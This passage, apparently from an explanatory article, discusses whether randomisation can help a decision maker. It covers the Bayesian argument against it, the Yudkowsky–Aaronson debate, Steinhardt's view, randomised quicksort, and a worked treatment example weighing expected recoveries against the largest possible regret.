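A Bayesian would reject the starting point of these problems and put a prior on the possible worlds, which turns the objective back into an expected reward, as it does for experiments. If the doctor believes that the first strain has probability w, the better drug cures the patient with probability max(w, 1 − w). This is at least 1/2, so the coin has no advantage.

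The question led to a long argument on an internet forum after Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that randomness can never help and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed. Steinhardt, in *The Power of Noise*, accepts the Bayesian argument as "pretty iron-clad" but argues that people should sometimes not reason as Bayesians. In one of his examples, a person who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing on average by randomising, without working out how the opponent thinks.

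Quicksort is another example. This sorting method is fast on most lists but slow on certain orderings. A programmer could assume that those orderings are rare, but the assumption would have to hold for every program that calls the routine. If the routine makes its internal choices at random, its expected running time is good for every list, so nobody needs a prior over the inputs.

Yudkowsky replied that once a random bit is 0 or 1, it affects a program in the same way wherever it came from, so an explanation of why the program works should not depend on the bit being random. He made an exception for opponents who might predict or read the bits, and for studies that might otherwise share an accidental pattern. Another commenter answered that people who analyse such programs usually have to assume true randomness, because nobody can work out a useful prior over the exact sequence of bits.

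The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether a decision maker should rely on one prior. In the treatment example, suppose the prior gives probability 1/4 to an effect of +0.30 and 3/4 to −0.10. The expected effect is then zero, so treating everyone, no one or 75% of patients is equally good, and a Bayesian with this prior can randomise but gains nothing by it. If the expected effect is instead +0.10, treating only 75% of patients leads to 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 fewer expected recoveries per patient than treating everyone, but reduces the largest possible regret from 0.10 to 0.075. A clinic that trusts its prior has no reason to accept fewer expected recoveries, but one that doubts its prior may do so to reduce the largest possible regret.
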